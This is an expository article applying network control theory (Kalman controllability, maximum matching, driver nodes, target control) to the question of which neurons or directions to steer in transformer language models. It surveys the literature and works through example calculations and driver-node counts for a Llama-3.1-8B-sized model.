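# Finding Small Sets of Control Points in Large Neural Networks

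## The problem of choosing where to intervene

Network control theory is the branch of network science that studies how to steer a whole system by acting on a few of its components. Researchers have applied it to power grids, gene networks and brains, where nobody can act on every component and the wiring diagram is often incomplete. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is also a network, and it is unusually convenient to work with because anyone who has the model's files knows every connection strength exactly and can set any internal value while the model runs. Methods for finding which genes or generators to act on might therefore also work for finding neurons.

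Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each, or about 459,000 in all. Suppose someone wants to shift one behaviour, such as how often the model refuses a request. They need to find a few neurons to change, and how much to change them, so that the behaviour shifts on every prompt while everything else stays roughly the same. Testing every combination is infeasible, since there are about 105 billion pairs of neurons alone. A control point is any place where someone intervenes from outside the model, whether a neuron or a direction in the model's internal space. A control set is a group of control points that work together.

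The main reason to want a small set is precision. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) intervened on one component of Llama-2-7B-Chat with 128 internal values. The model answered 70.52% of yes-or-no questions correctly without intervention, 73.70% with the better of two existing methods, which changes all 128 values together, and 74.53% when only value number 84 was changed. Changing some of the other values made the model worse. Number 84 was the best of a sweep over a quarter of the values, so some of its lead may be luck. The researchers attribute the result to blocks of values mixing helpful and harmful parts, so that changing a whole block affects both. Their full method changes at most 100 values across the model and averaged 61.34% over five tasks, against 59.49% for the best rival.

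Small sets can also have almost no effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the same method with ten values on a different task, getting two Gemma-2 models to include a given concept in their answers. On the larger model, the average gain was 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.06 for a written instruction. This rules out any general claim that ten well-chosen values will suffice. It doesn't quite contradict the result from Feng and colleagues, who tuned the number of values for each task and used seven tasks, five of which had a single correct answer.

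There are other reasons to care. A small intervention needs no retraining and costs almost nothing to run, and a person can inspect ten neurons one by one to see what else activates them, which nobody can do with half a million. And a small set that breaks a model is worth knowing about before an attacker or an accident finds it. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that collapses completely when the experimenters silence three units out of 1.1 billion. (That count uses "neuron" far more broadly than this one does.)

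### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 entries. This vector then travels through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, write one layer as two additions:

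$$z = h + f(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h' = z + g(\mathrm{Norm}(z)).$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream entering the layer and $h'$ is the residual stream leaving it, and Norm rescales each vector to a standard size. The function $f$ is attention, which computes for each token a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones. It is the only step that moves information between tokens. The function $g$ is the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

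The feed-forward block is where the neurons are. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, its activation $a_i$, and the block's output is a sum:

$$g = \sum_i a_i\, v_i.$$

The vector $v_i$ is the neuron's write direction. It is fixed after training, so the neuron can only add more or less of that vector to the stream. Later layers then respond to the change.

Steering changes these internal values while the model runs, without changing the weights. The simplest version adds a multiple of a vector to the residual stream at one layer, so $r$ becomes $r + t\,v$, where $t$ is the dose. If $v$ is a neuron's write direction, this turns that neuron up or down. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, found a neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B that switches English output to Chinese, and another in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model multiply when it should add. Too large a dose makes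 the output repetitive nonsense. The vector can also be a direction that belongs to no single neuron, such as the average difference between activations on polite text and on rude text.

This makes "small" ambiguous. A steering vector changes all 4,096 entries of the residual stream, which is a large intervention by Feng and colleagues' measure, but it is a single control point with one adjustable strength. The same is true of a single neuron, since its write direction generally affects every entry too.

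### A linear system and the test for controllability

Control theory begins with something much simpler than a transformer. A linear dynamical system has a state $x(t)$, the list of $N$ numbers that describes it at step $t$, and it moves by the rule

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t).$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the matrix $A$ is how strongly node $j$ acts on node $i$. The input $u(t)$ is the external signal at step $t$, and $B$ specifies which nodes receive it.

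Take two nodes, with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In a two-node network, each node keeps half its value from one step to the next. Node 1 also passes its full value to node 2, and node 2 passes nothing back. Both nodes start at zero, and the target is $(0, 1)$, with node 1 at zero and node 2 at one. If the input enters at node 1, an input of 1 at the first step gives $(1, 0)$. Without further input, the next state would be $(0.5, 1)$, so an input of $-0.5$ at the second step gives $(0, 1)$. Two inputs chosen the same way can reach any other pair of values. If the input enters at node 2 instead, node 1 stays at zero, so the system cannot reach any state where node 1 is nonzero.

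A system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. The standard test is Rudolf Kalman's rank condition, which Liu and Barabási (2016) set out in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*. Line up the matrices

$$\mathcal{C} = [\,B,\; AB,\; A^2B,\; \dots,\; A^{N-1}B\,].$$

The system is controllable exactly when $\mathcal{C}$ has rank $N$, meaning that its columns contain $N$ independent directions. The reasoning is short. $B$ holds the directions in which an input moves the state at once, $AB$ holds where that push has gone one step later, and so on. From a standing start, every state the system can reach is some mixture of these columns. Powers of $A$ beyond $N-1$ add no new directions, so the list can stop there. In the example,

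$$\text{input at node 1: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{input at node 2: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix has rank 2 and the second has rank 1.

Control can fail even when the input reaches every node. Liu and Barabási give the example of a hub that drives two leaves. An input at the hub moves both leaves, but always in the same proportion, so no signal can set them independently. Adding a second input at either leaf solves the problem.

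The test has two weaknesses that matter for large networks. First, it does not measure how large an input is needed. If the link from node 1 to node 2 had strength 0.000001, the rank would still be 2, but reaching $(0,1)$ in two steps would take an input of a million. Second, the calculation becomes unreliable for large $N$, because high powers of $A$ produce enormous or tiny numbers, which lead to large rounding errors.

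Amo Alonso and Pavone apply this picture to a transformer by treating depth as time. The activations after each layer are the state, the next layer is the rule that updates it, and a steering vector is the input $u$. A transformer fits only loosely, because every layer has its own rule, the rules are strongly nonlinear, and the run ends after a fixed number of steps. Amo Alonso and Pavone consider a full analysis largely out of reach. Still, there is some evidence that the linear theory is useful. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that small linear models capture the local response of activations from layer to layer, and do so better as the language models grow.

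### Four goals of control

People use "control" for at least four different aims, and a control set that serves one can be useless or needlessly large for another.

Kalman's condition tests whether a system can be driven to any state. For a language model, that would mean setting the thousands of numbers in the residual stream to any combination. Most such combinations are probably unlike any that occur when the model is used, and it's hard to think of a practical reason to want them.

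Controlling chosen outputs is a weaker requirement than controlling the full state. Only some readout of the state matters, $y = Hx$ in the linear case, and the rest of the state can take any value. In the two-node example, an input at node 2 fails Kalman's test but still controls node 2. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language and image models in *GenCtrl*. They call a model controllable on a set of output values, such as levels of formality, if inputs can produce every value in the set from any starting prompt. They mainly used prompts as the input and found that the models were seldom controllable, even on simple tasks.

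Moving a system from one stable behaviour to another is a separate problem. Many nonlinear systems have attractors, which are states or cycles they return to after small disturbances. Liu and Barabási give the example of a cell that needs to go from a diseased state to a healthy one. The intervention can stop once the cell reaches the region from which it moves to the healthy state by itself. The two-node system can't illustrate this because it always decays to zero without input. It is doubtful that steering ever works this way in a language model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) looked for signs that an early pulse of steering turns into a self-sustaining task state and found none. The effect of steering might still persist in another way, because the model's own words become part of its next input.

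The fourth goal is to raise or lower one behavioural score, such as the probability of refusing. For a small dose $t$, the score changes by roughly $t$ times the gain, which is the change in the score per unit of intervention at the control point. Any control point with a nonzero gain will move the score a little. In the example, if the score is the sum of the two nodes, an input at either node will change it. One control point is therefore enough, and the hard parts are determining how far the score can move before the output degrades and what else changes with it.

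Steering a language model usually has this fourth goal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the intended effect as a change in the target behaviour with acceptable changes elsewhere. Sometimes the aim is instead to hold a score within a band, as in a controller that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe, which is closer to controlling an output. Limiting the changes elsewhere is hard. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, and found that no activation-steering method beat a well-written prompt on the target without causing more damage elsewhere. Stronger steering generally brought larger side effects. The score can also move the wrong way, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) notes earlier work in which some concepts responded in reverse. A control set that shifts behaviour reliably therefore has to move the score in the intended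 direction on prompts that weren't used to choose the set, at a strength that leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact.

Kalman's condition does not require control to leave other things alone, and neither do the three main tools that network science offers for choosing control sets. None of these tools was developed to shift a single score. Maximum matching, a method of pairing up the links in a wiring diagram, gives the smallest number of driver nodes (nodes that each need their own input) for full controllability, without any knowledge of connection strengths. The controllability Gramian, a matrix computed from $A$ and $B$, gives the least energy needed for each change of state, and so a way to compare control sets. Feedback vertex sets, groups of nodes whose removal breaks every loop in a network, can serve as control sets that move even a nonlinear system from one attractor to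 another.

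## Finding driver nodes from the wiring alone

Checking Kalman's rank condition requires knowing the strength of every connection, and for most networks nobody has measured all of these strengths. A biologist may know that one gene regulates another without knowing how strongly. In 1974 the control theorist Ching-Tai Lin worked out how to judge controllability from the wiring diagram alone, meaning a list of which nodes act on which.

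Lin treated every entry of $A$ and $B$ as either a fixed zero, where no link exists, or a free number, where one does. A network is structurally controllable if at least one choice of the free numbers passes Kalman's test. If one choice passes, a random choice passes with probability 1. This is because the test fails only when certain polynomials in the connection strengths all equal zero, and a polynomial that is nonzero somewhere can equal zero only on a set of values with zero volume, just as a curve in a plane has zero area.

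Liu and Barabási give an example with three nodes. Node 1 receives the input and feeds nodes 2 and 3, which also feed each other. If $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from node $j$ to node $i$, the network is uncontrollable only when

$$a_{32}\,a_{21}^2 = a_{23}\,a_{31}^2.$$

If all four strengths are exactly 1, the equation holds, and nodes 2 and 3 move together. If any one strength is raised to 1.01, the equation no longer holds and the network becomes controllable.

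Some networks do have links of equal strength, and the exceptions matter a lot for them. If every node links to every other with the same strength, the structural theory gives one driver node, while the exact calculation gives $N-1$. Liu and Barabási warn that the theory can give the wrong number whenever the strengths depend on one another.

By Lin's theorem, a network is structurally controllable exactly when it meets two conditions. First, every node must be reachable from some input along directed links. Second, the network must contain no dilation, which is a set of nodes that receives links from fewer sources than it has members, counting inputs as sources. The hub with two leaves from the previous section contains a dilation, because its two leaves have only the hub as a source.

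Lin also combined the two conditions into one, using a structure called a "cactus". A cactus is a path that starts at an input, possibly with closed loops attached to it by one link each. The network meets both conditions if separate cacti cover all the nodes.

### From a matching to a set of driver nodes

Lin's theorem can test a given set of inputs, but it gives no quick way to find the smallest set. Trying every set of nodes would take $2^N - 1$ tests. Maximum matching avoids this search. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2013), in *Structural controllability of complex networks based on preferential matching*, credit Commault with an early proof that matching gives the minimum number of inputs. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, made matching a practical method for large real networks, and most later work on driver nodes starts from their paper.

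A matching is a set of links in which no two share a starting node or an ending node. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split each node into an out-copy and an in-copy. A link from node $i$ to node $j$ now joins the out-copy of $i$ to the in-copy of $j$.
2. Find the largest set of these links that uses no copy twice. This is the maximum matching, $M^*$.
3. List the nodes whose in-copy has no chosen link. These unmatched nodes are the drivers.
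4. Give each driver its own input signal. If every node has a match, pick any one node as the driver.

The number of driver nodes is therefore

$$N_D = \max(1,\; N - |M^*|).$$

The usual algorithm for step 2 is Hopcroft and Karp's. It improves a matching by searching for a chain that begins and ends at unmatched copies and alternates between links outside and inside the matching. Swapping the two kinds of link along the chain adds one link to the matching. When no such chain remains, the matching is as large as it can be. The running time grows at most as $\sqrt{N}\,L$, where $L$ is the number of links. For a map of 281,903 web pages with 2.3 million links, that is on the order of a billion steps, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.

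The procedure works because the chosen links form separate paths and loops. Each path begins at an unmatched node, so an input there travels down the whole path. Every later node has its own source, which rules out dilations. A loop has no unmatched node, but it can receive a signal from a path through another link, or from an existing input through an extra connection.

In a star where node 1 feeds nodes 2 and 3, both links start at the out-copy of node 1, so a matching can contain only one of them. With three nodes and one matched link, $N_D = 3 - 1 = 2$. The drivers are node 1 and whichever leaf is unmatched.

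A six-node network shows how the choice can branch. Its links are 1→2, 2→3, 2→4, 4→5 and 5→6. Node 2 feeds both 3 and 4, so the matching must drop one of those two links, and the other four links fit together. That gives $N_D = 6 - 4 = 2$, with two possible answers:

- If the matching keeps 2→3, the drivers are nodes 1 and 4, and the paths are 1→2→3 and 4→5→6.
- If it keeps 2→4, the drivers are nodes 1 and 3. The first path is 1→2→4→5→6, and node 3 is on its own.

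### Driver nodes in real networks

Liu and colleagues ran this procedure on 37 real networks. They also computed the driver count for two kinds of null model. One shuffles the links but keeps every node's number of incoming and outgoing links, its in-degree and out-degree. The other keeps only the total numbers of nodes and links. The results for eight of the networks give a sense of the range:

| Network | Nodes | Drivers needed | Links shuffled, degrees kept | Fully random |
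|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation | 4,441 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 8.3% |
| Web pages at nd.edu | 325,729 | 67.7% | 62.2% | 1.2% |
| Little Rock food web | 183 | 54.1% | 20.0% | 0.5% |
| *E. coli* metabolism | 2,275 | 38.2% | 21.8% | 12.9% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% | 28.7% | 39.6% |
| *C. elegans* neurons | 297 | 16.5% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| Slashdot trust network | 82,168 | 4.5% | 27.8% | 0.002% |
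| Staff of a manufacturing firm | 77 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The four gene networks needed between 75% and 97% of their nodes as drivers, while several social networks needed very few. This surprised Liu and colleagues, who had expected gene networks to need few drivers, because gene regulation exists to control the cell, and social networks to be hard to control.

A figure of 80% or 90% for a gene network mostly reflects how many genes regulate nothing else. A node with no outgoing links can't match any other node, so a network needs at least as many drivers as it has such nodes. Ghasemi, Pósfai and D'Souza (2019), in *Diversity of structural controllability of complex networks with given degree sequence*, state that $N_D$ is at least the number of nodes without outgoing links and at least the number without incoming ones. Liu and Barabási report that a surplus of nodes without outgoing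 links accounts for most drivers in gene networks. Biologists can still convert one cell type into another with a few genes, because that takes far less than full control.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the driver count depends mainly on the nodes' degrees, regardless of which nodes the links connect. The table supports this for yeast and the web pages. The conclusion fits badly for Slashdot, where shuffling multiplies the count by six, and for the Little Rock food web, where shuffling cuts it by more than half. Their plot of real against shuffled networks covers six orders of magnitude, so a factor of six looks small. Ghasemi and colleagues approached the same question by constructing the networks with the most and the fewest drivers for a given list of degrees. For a network with 10 nodes and 11 links, the count could be anything from 2 to 4. In real networks, the gap between the two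 extremes varied greatly, and hubs, which are nodes with very many links, strongly affected the maximum.

A formula can also predict the average fraction of driver nodes from the nodes' degrees. *Controllability and maximum matchings of complex networks* (Zhao and Zhou, 2019) showed that Liu and colleagues' version holds only when incoming and outgoing links follow the same distribution. Otherwise, it can predict too few drivers.

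In a large random network, the driver fraction falls steeply with density, roughly as $e^{-k/2}$, where $k$ is the average number of links per node, counting both directions. That is about 0.7% at ten links per node and 0.005% at twenty. The fraction falls more slowly when nodes differ widely in degree. Random networks in which every node has at least three incoming and three outgoing links typically need just one driver, however their degrees are otherwise distributed. The count also drops to one if each node's own decay or persistence counts as a link to itself, because every node can then match itself.

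### Whether drivers avoid hubs

Liu and colleagues found that driver nodes tend not to be hubs, even though hubs seem the natural places to control a network. They sorted the nodes of two kinds of model network into three equal groups by degree, and the share of drivers was much smaller among the hubs than among the nodes with few links. In the real networks, the average driver had about as many links as the average node, or fewer.

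This finding has not held up as a general rule. Zhang, Lv and colleagues pointed out that it rested on a small sample of the possible driver sets. They changed the algorithm to match low-degree nodes first, which leaves high-degree nodes as drivers wherever possible. In a world trade network, the resulting driver set included 88.9% of the nodes with more than 20 links and none of the other nodes, which made up 66.2% of the network. In some networks, even ordinary random sampling gave drivers with at least average degree.

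The direction of the links explains most of the disagreement. Each incoming link gives a node another chance to be matched, while its outgoing links don't help it. Consistent with this, Jia and Barabási (2013) found that a node's chance of being a driver falls with its in-degree and doesn't depend on its out-degree. When Zhang, Lv and colleagues reversed links so that more of them ran from high-degree to low-degree nodes, the average degree of the drivers rose in most networks.

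The result also depends on whether the state variables belong to the nodes or the links. Liu and Barabási describe a model in which they belong to the links, as with messages, and each node converts incoming signals into outgoing ones. The drivers in that model are mainly the nodes with more outgoing than incoming links, so they tend to be hubs, and networks with very unequal degrees become easier to control. The same wiring diagram can therefore lead to nearly opposite choices of driver nodes, depending on where the state is defined.

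### Many minimum sets

The six-node network has two minimum sets, and large networks usually have a huge number. Above a certain density, the number of maximum matchings in a random network grows exponentially. The algorithm returns one of them, depending on details such as the order in which it visits the nodes, so appearing in a single driver set is weak evidence that a node is special.

Liu and Barabási classify a node as critical if it is in every minimum driver set, intermittent if it is in some, and redundant if it is in none. In the six-node network, node 1 is critical, nodes 3 and 4 are intermittent, and the rest are redundant. Networks with the same $N_D$ can have very different numbers of each type. Liu and Barabási show two networks that each need four drivers and have one critical node, but one has 23 redundant nodes and the other has 3. In some dense networks, more than 90% of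 the nodes can serve as drivers, so knowing the minimum count barely helps a user choose which nodes to pick.

One proposed remedy is to score each node over many driver sets. In *Control contribution identifies top driver nodes in complex networks*, Zhang, Garas and Schweitzer (2019) multiply the share of minimum sets that contain the node by the largest fraction of the network that the node controls in any of them. With the two sets of the six-node network weighted equally, node 1 scores $1 \times 5/6 \approx 0.83$, node 4 scores $1/2 \times 3/6 = 0.25$, and node 3 scores $1/2 \times 1/6 \approx 0.08$. Large networks have too many sets to list, so the method samples them at random until the scores stop changing.

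Zhang, Garas and Schweitzer tested the score on two synthetic and two real networks of 1,000 to 1,318 nodes. They took the top-ranked nodes under six schemes, including a random order, and computed how much of the network each group could control. Ranking by control contribution did best, and ranking by out-degree did worst. But the test measured control using structural controllability, the same theory that underlies the score, so it doesn't show whether applying input to those nodes would have more effect in a real system.

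Other researchers looked for nodes that matter in every control scheme without being drivers. Zhang, Pan and Zhang (2022), in *Control hubs of complex networks and a polynomial-time identification algorithm*, define a control hub as a node that is in the middle of a path in every control scheme, never at the head or tail. In the six-node network these are nodes 2 and 5. Control hubs can be found without counting all the schemes, which is infeasible for large networks. The algorithm lists every node that can be a head, reverses all the links to list every node that can be a tail, and removes both groups. Its running time grows like that of a single matching. Disturbing a control hub may make the network uncontrollable by any scheme, so control hubs are more obviously useful for deciding what to protect than where to steer.

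### Controlling only chosen nodes

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Target control of complex networks*, dropped the demand for full control. In target control, the only outputs that matter are the values of chosen nodes. Kalman's test needs only a small change. If the matrix $H$ picks out the $S$ target nodes, the condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,HB,\; HAB,\; HA^2B,\; \dots,\; HA^{N-1}B\,] = S.$$

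Gao and colleagues proved that in a network without loops, a single driver can control any set of targets that are all at different distances from it. A pulse from the driver reaches these targets at different times, so a timed series of pulses can set each target to its own value. In the six-node network, where full control takes two drivers, node 1 alone can control five nodes (1, 2, 3, 5 and 6), which are zero to four steps away. It can't control nodes 3 and 4 together because both are two steps away.

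Gao and colleagues give a seven-node network in which target control likewise needs only one driver, while full control needs three. But in their simulation, which moved nodes from 0 to 10, the single input used for target control varied by hundreds, while the three inputs used for full control stayed in single digits.

With several drivers, there is no equally simple rule. Gao and colleagues use a greedy method that matches the targets to nodes that feed them, treats those nodes as the new targets, and repeats. Any target left unmatched becomes a driver. Zhang, Wang and Lv found in *Efficient target control of complex networks based on preferential matching* (2017) that the resulting set of drivers depends on the order of matching, and they got smaller sets by arranging the order carefully.

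The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is both fast and always exact. Someya, Akutsu and Nacher (2024), in *Target control of linear directed networks based on the path cover problem*, solve a stricter version quickly by covering the targets with separate paths and loops. Such a cover guarantees control but can require more drivers than necessary. In the six-node network, separate paths to targets 3 and 5 require two drivers because both routes from node 1 go through node 2, even though node 1 alone is enough by the distance rule.

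The number of drivers that target control saves depends on the targets, and a small set of targets can still need many drivers. Gao and colleagues compared the driver count with a proportional share, under which controlling 10% of the nodes would take 10% of the drivers needed for full control. In random networks of 10,000 nodes, targets scattered at random needed more than their share. In networks with large hubs, targets clustered in one neighbourhood needed less. In the worm *C. elegans*, muscles make up about a quarter of the mapped network, but Someya and colleagues found that controlling them takes 98.9% as many drivers as controlling the whole network. In the brain of a fly larva, only one of the three classes of output neurons they examined needed less than its share.

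### Inputs and the components they touch

$N_D$ is the number of independent input signals, and one signal can go to many nodes. Liu and Barabási call every node that receives an input signal directly an actuator, and keep "driver" for nodes that don't share a signal. Their five-node example needs two inputs and three actuators. In that network, node 5 has a link to itself and no link from any other node. The procedure doesn't count it as a driver because its self-link matches it, but no signal can reach it from the rest of the network, so one of the two inputs must connect to it directly.

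The gap can be much larger. A network of a hundred separate two-node loops has a perfect matching, so $N_D = 1$, but the one signal has to be applied to all hundred loops. A steering vector similarly applies one signal to the whole residual stream. Someone who wants to alter only ten neurons needs few actuators, which a small $N_D$ doesn't guarantee.

Finding the fewest actuators is a different problem from finding the fewest drivers. According to Liu and Barabási, the actuator problem is NP-hard when the connection strengths are known and fixed. If structural controllability is enough, a fast algorithm exists. It starts with the drivers and adds only the actuators needed to reach parts of the network that receive no links from the rest of the network.

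## What driver-node counts say about a transformer

Maximum matching takes a list of nodes and a list of directed links, but a transformer's design instead specifies matrices and the order in which to apply them. Anyone looking for driver nodes therefore has to decide what counts as a node, a link and a time step, and these decisions largely determine how many driver nodes they find.

There are at least four candidates for the nodes. The entries of the residual stream are the most literal choice, and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 of them. But after a small adjustment to the rescaling step, rotating the whole stream and undoing the rotation in every matrix that reads from it leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The links between individual entries all change, so a method that picks out particular entries could pick different ones in two models that behave identically. Neurons avoid this problem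 because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. An attention head, one of 32 units that work in parallel in each attention step, is an awkward node because it outputs 128 numbers instead of one. The last candidate is the learned feature. To find such features, researchers train a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, whose length the researchers choose.

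### Neurons as units

If a neuron mixes several unrelated concepts, turning it up will have several unrelated effects. Researchers long believed that most neurons were like this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding. The most famous mixed neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

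In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this view rests on misread evidence. The essay reports audits of Qwen3-32B that treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Scores from 2023 were much lower. The median neuron in Anthropic's small one-layer model got 0 out of 14, and an OpenAI project rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The new audits are preliminary, and Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak activations the auditor includes.

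For control, a neuron's output matters more than what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neuron outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is a question about who wrote one of the Gospels. Judged only by the texts that activate it, the neuron seems to mix two topics, but its output is the same in both. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which is less encouraging for small control sets.

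A model seems to rely on only some of its neurons at any moment. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are mixed. Neurons therefore look like reasonable nodes, and much better ones than they did in 2023, but a large model uses many of them for every token.

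### Links and time

The simplest choice of links is the weights. Each neuron reads from and writes to all 4,096 entries of the stream, and hardly any weight is exactly zero, so the wiring diagram is nearly as dense as the architecture allows. Lin's distinction between absent and present links therefore carries almost no information. A researcher can delete the weakest links, but any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and many weak links together can outweigh a few strong ones.

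Another option is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in one layer on a later layer. It differs from token to token because the model is nonlinear, so researchers often average it over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the derivatives at some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. To address this, they group similar activations, fit a Jacobian to each group, and combine the results with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups.

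Linear models of this kind can describe small changes well but fail for large ones. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task when added at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer towards one task each when added separately, but towards an unrelated task when added together. A link with one fixed strength can't represent either result.

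Links can also represent measured causal effects. An experimenter could disable one neuron at a time and record how every later neuron changes, but this would take about 459,000 runs for a single prompt. Estimating the effects from gradients takes far less computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such estimates to trace circuits, and reports that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement.

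A transformer's time steps can be either its layers or its tokens. If they are layers, the process ends after 32 steps, and each step has its own rule. If they are tokens, the process lasts as long as the text, but the state grows with every token because attention can use all the earlier ones.

### Every unit as a node

The driver counts below are new calculations, not published results. They come from applying the matching procedure to a single token in a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B: 32 layers, a residual stream 4,096 wide and 14,336 neurons per layer.

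Suppose first that every unit is a node. The stream appears 33 times, once before the first layer and once after each layer, so the number of nodes is

$$33 \times 4{,}096 + 32 \times 14{,}336 = 593{,}920.$$

Each stream entry links to all the neurons in the next layer. It also links to all the entries after that layer, if attention counts as a dense set of links from stream to stream. Each neuron links to all the entries after its layer.

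Within one layer, the 14,336 neurons receive links only from the 4,096 stream entries before them. Each entry can be the source of only one match, so at least 10,240 neurons go unmatched. The 4,096 entries after the layer can all get their matches from neurons. Finally, the 4,096 entries before the first layer receive no links at all, so they are unmatched too. The count is

$$N_D = 4{,}096 + 32 \times (14{,}336 - 4{,}096) = 331{,}776,$$

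or about 56% of the nodes.

Knowing the weights doesn't lower the count if the model's weight matrices have full rank. Liu and Barabási give an exact formula for networks with known link weights. For a network without loops, it reduces to the number of nodes minus the rank of $A$, which is again 331,776 in the full-rank case. Deleting weak links can't lower the count either, because it can't enlarge the matching.

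The 56% comes entirely from a mismatch in widths. Nobody can set 14,336 neurons independently by adjusting the 4,096 numbers they read from. Engineers chose both widths before training began, so a model with random weights has the same driver count as the trained one. Other ways of drawing the same model give very different counts:

| What the nodes are | Nodes | Drivers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
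| Stream entries and neurons at every layer | 593,920 | 331,776 | 56% |
| The same, with an extra copy of the stream after each attention step | 724,992 | 331,776 | 46% |
| Stream entries and 65,536 learned features at every layer | 2,232,320 | 1,970,176 | 88% |
| Stream entries only, at every layer | 135,168 | 4,096 | 3% |
| Stream entries only, with depth as time | 4,096 | 1 | 0.02% |

Treating every layer's units as separate nodes creates another problem. Kalman's condition allows inputs to arrive at different times, so the driver-node count describes a transformer in which each layer works on a different pass at the same moment. In a single pass, each unit takes only one value, so setting all 593,920 units to arbitrary values would take 593,920 input numbers.

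### Depth as time

The last row of the table treats depth as time, following Amo Alonso and Pavone. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, every entry carries its own value forward along a skip connection. In the graph, each of the 4,096 nodes therefore has a link to itself. These self-links form a perfect matching, which gives $N_D = 1$. The layers also link every entry to every other, so by this count an input at any single entry is enough.

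The effect of self-links on driver counts was the subject of an earlier dispute. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, objected that Liu, Slotine and Barabási had left out what each node does by itself. Proteins degrade, and a nerve cell without input returns to its resting activity. Cowan and colleagues write this as

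$$\dot{x}_i = -p_i x_i + \sum_k a_{ik} x_k + \sum_j b_{ij} u_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the rate at which node $i$ returns to rest. Liu, Slotine and Barabási had in effect set every $p_i$ to zero unless the data included a self-link.

If the rates are free nonzero numbers, one input signal is enough to control any network. Suppose a system has no links between nodes, a different rate at each node, and one signal connected to all of them. This system passes Kalman's test, so by Lin's argument almost every other choice of strengths passes too. The signal doesn't need to connect to every node directly, as long as the others are downstream of the ones it connects to.

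The hub with two leaves shows how this can work. Suppose one leaf keeps 0.5 of its value at each step and the other keeps 0.6. Each pulse from the hub reaches both leaves equally, but an earlier pulse fades by a different amount in each leaf before a later one arrives. To leave the first leaf at 1 and the second at 0, the hub can send a pulse of −10 and then a pulse of 6. The pulses would have to be −1,000 and 501 if the rates were 0.5 and 0.501, and no pulses would work if the rates were identical.

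Cowan and colleagues called the conclusion that one input is enough to control a real network "neither reasonable nor practical" and took it as a reason to doubt the whole approach. They argued that, since almost every system is controllable in this sense, it is more useful to know whether a system is almost uncontrollable, meaning that some states take excessively large inputs to reach.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2015), including Liu and Slotine, called the one-input result "specious" in their reply, *Intrinsic dynamics induce global symmetry in network controllability*. They accepted the mathematics but objected to treating the strengths of self-links as independent, since similar components have similar dynamics. They proved that if every node has a self-link of the same strength, the driver count is the same as with no self-links, because such links shift all the eigenvalues of $A$ by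 the same amount and leave its eigenvectors unchanged. In simulated random networks, the count fell as the number of different strengths rose, and it reached one when all the strengths were independent.

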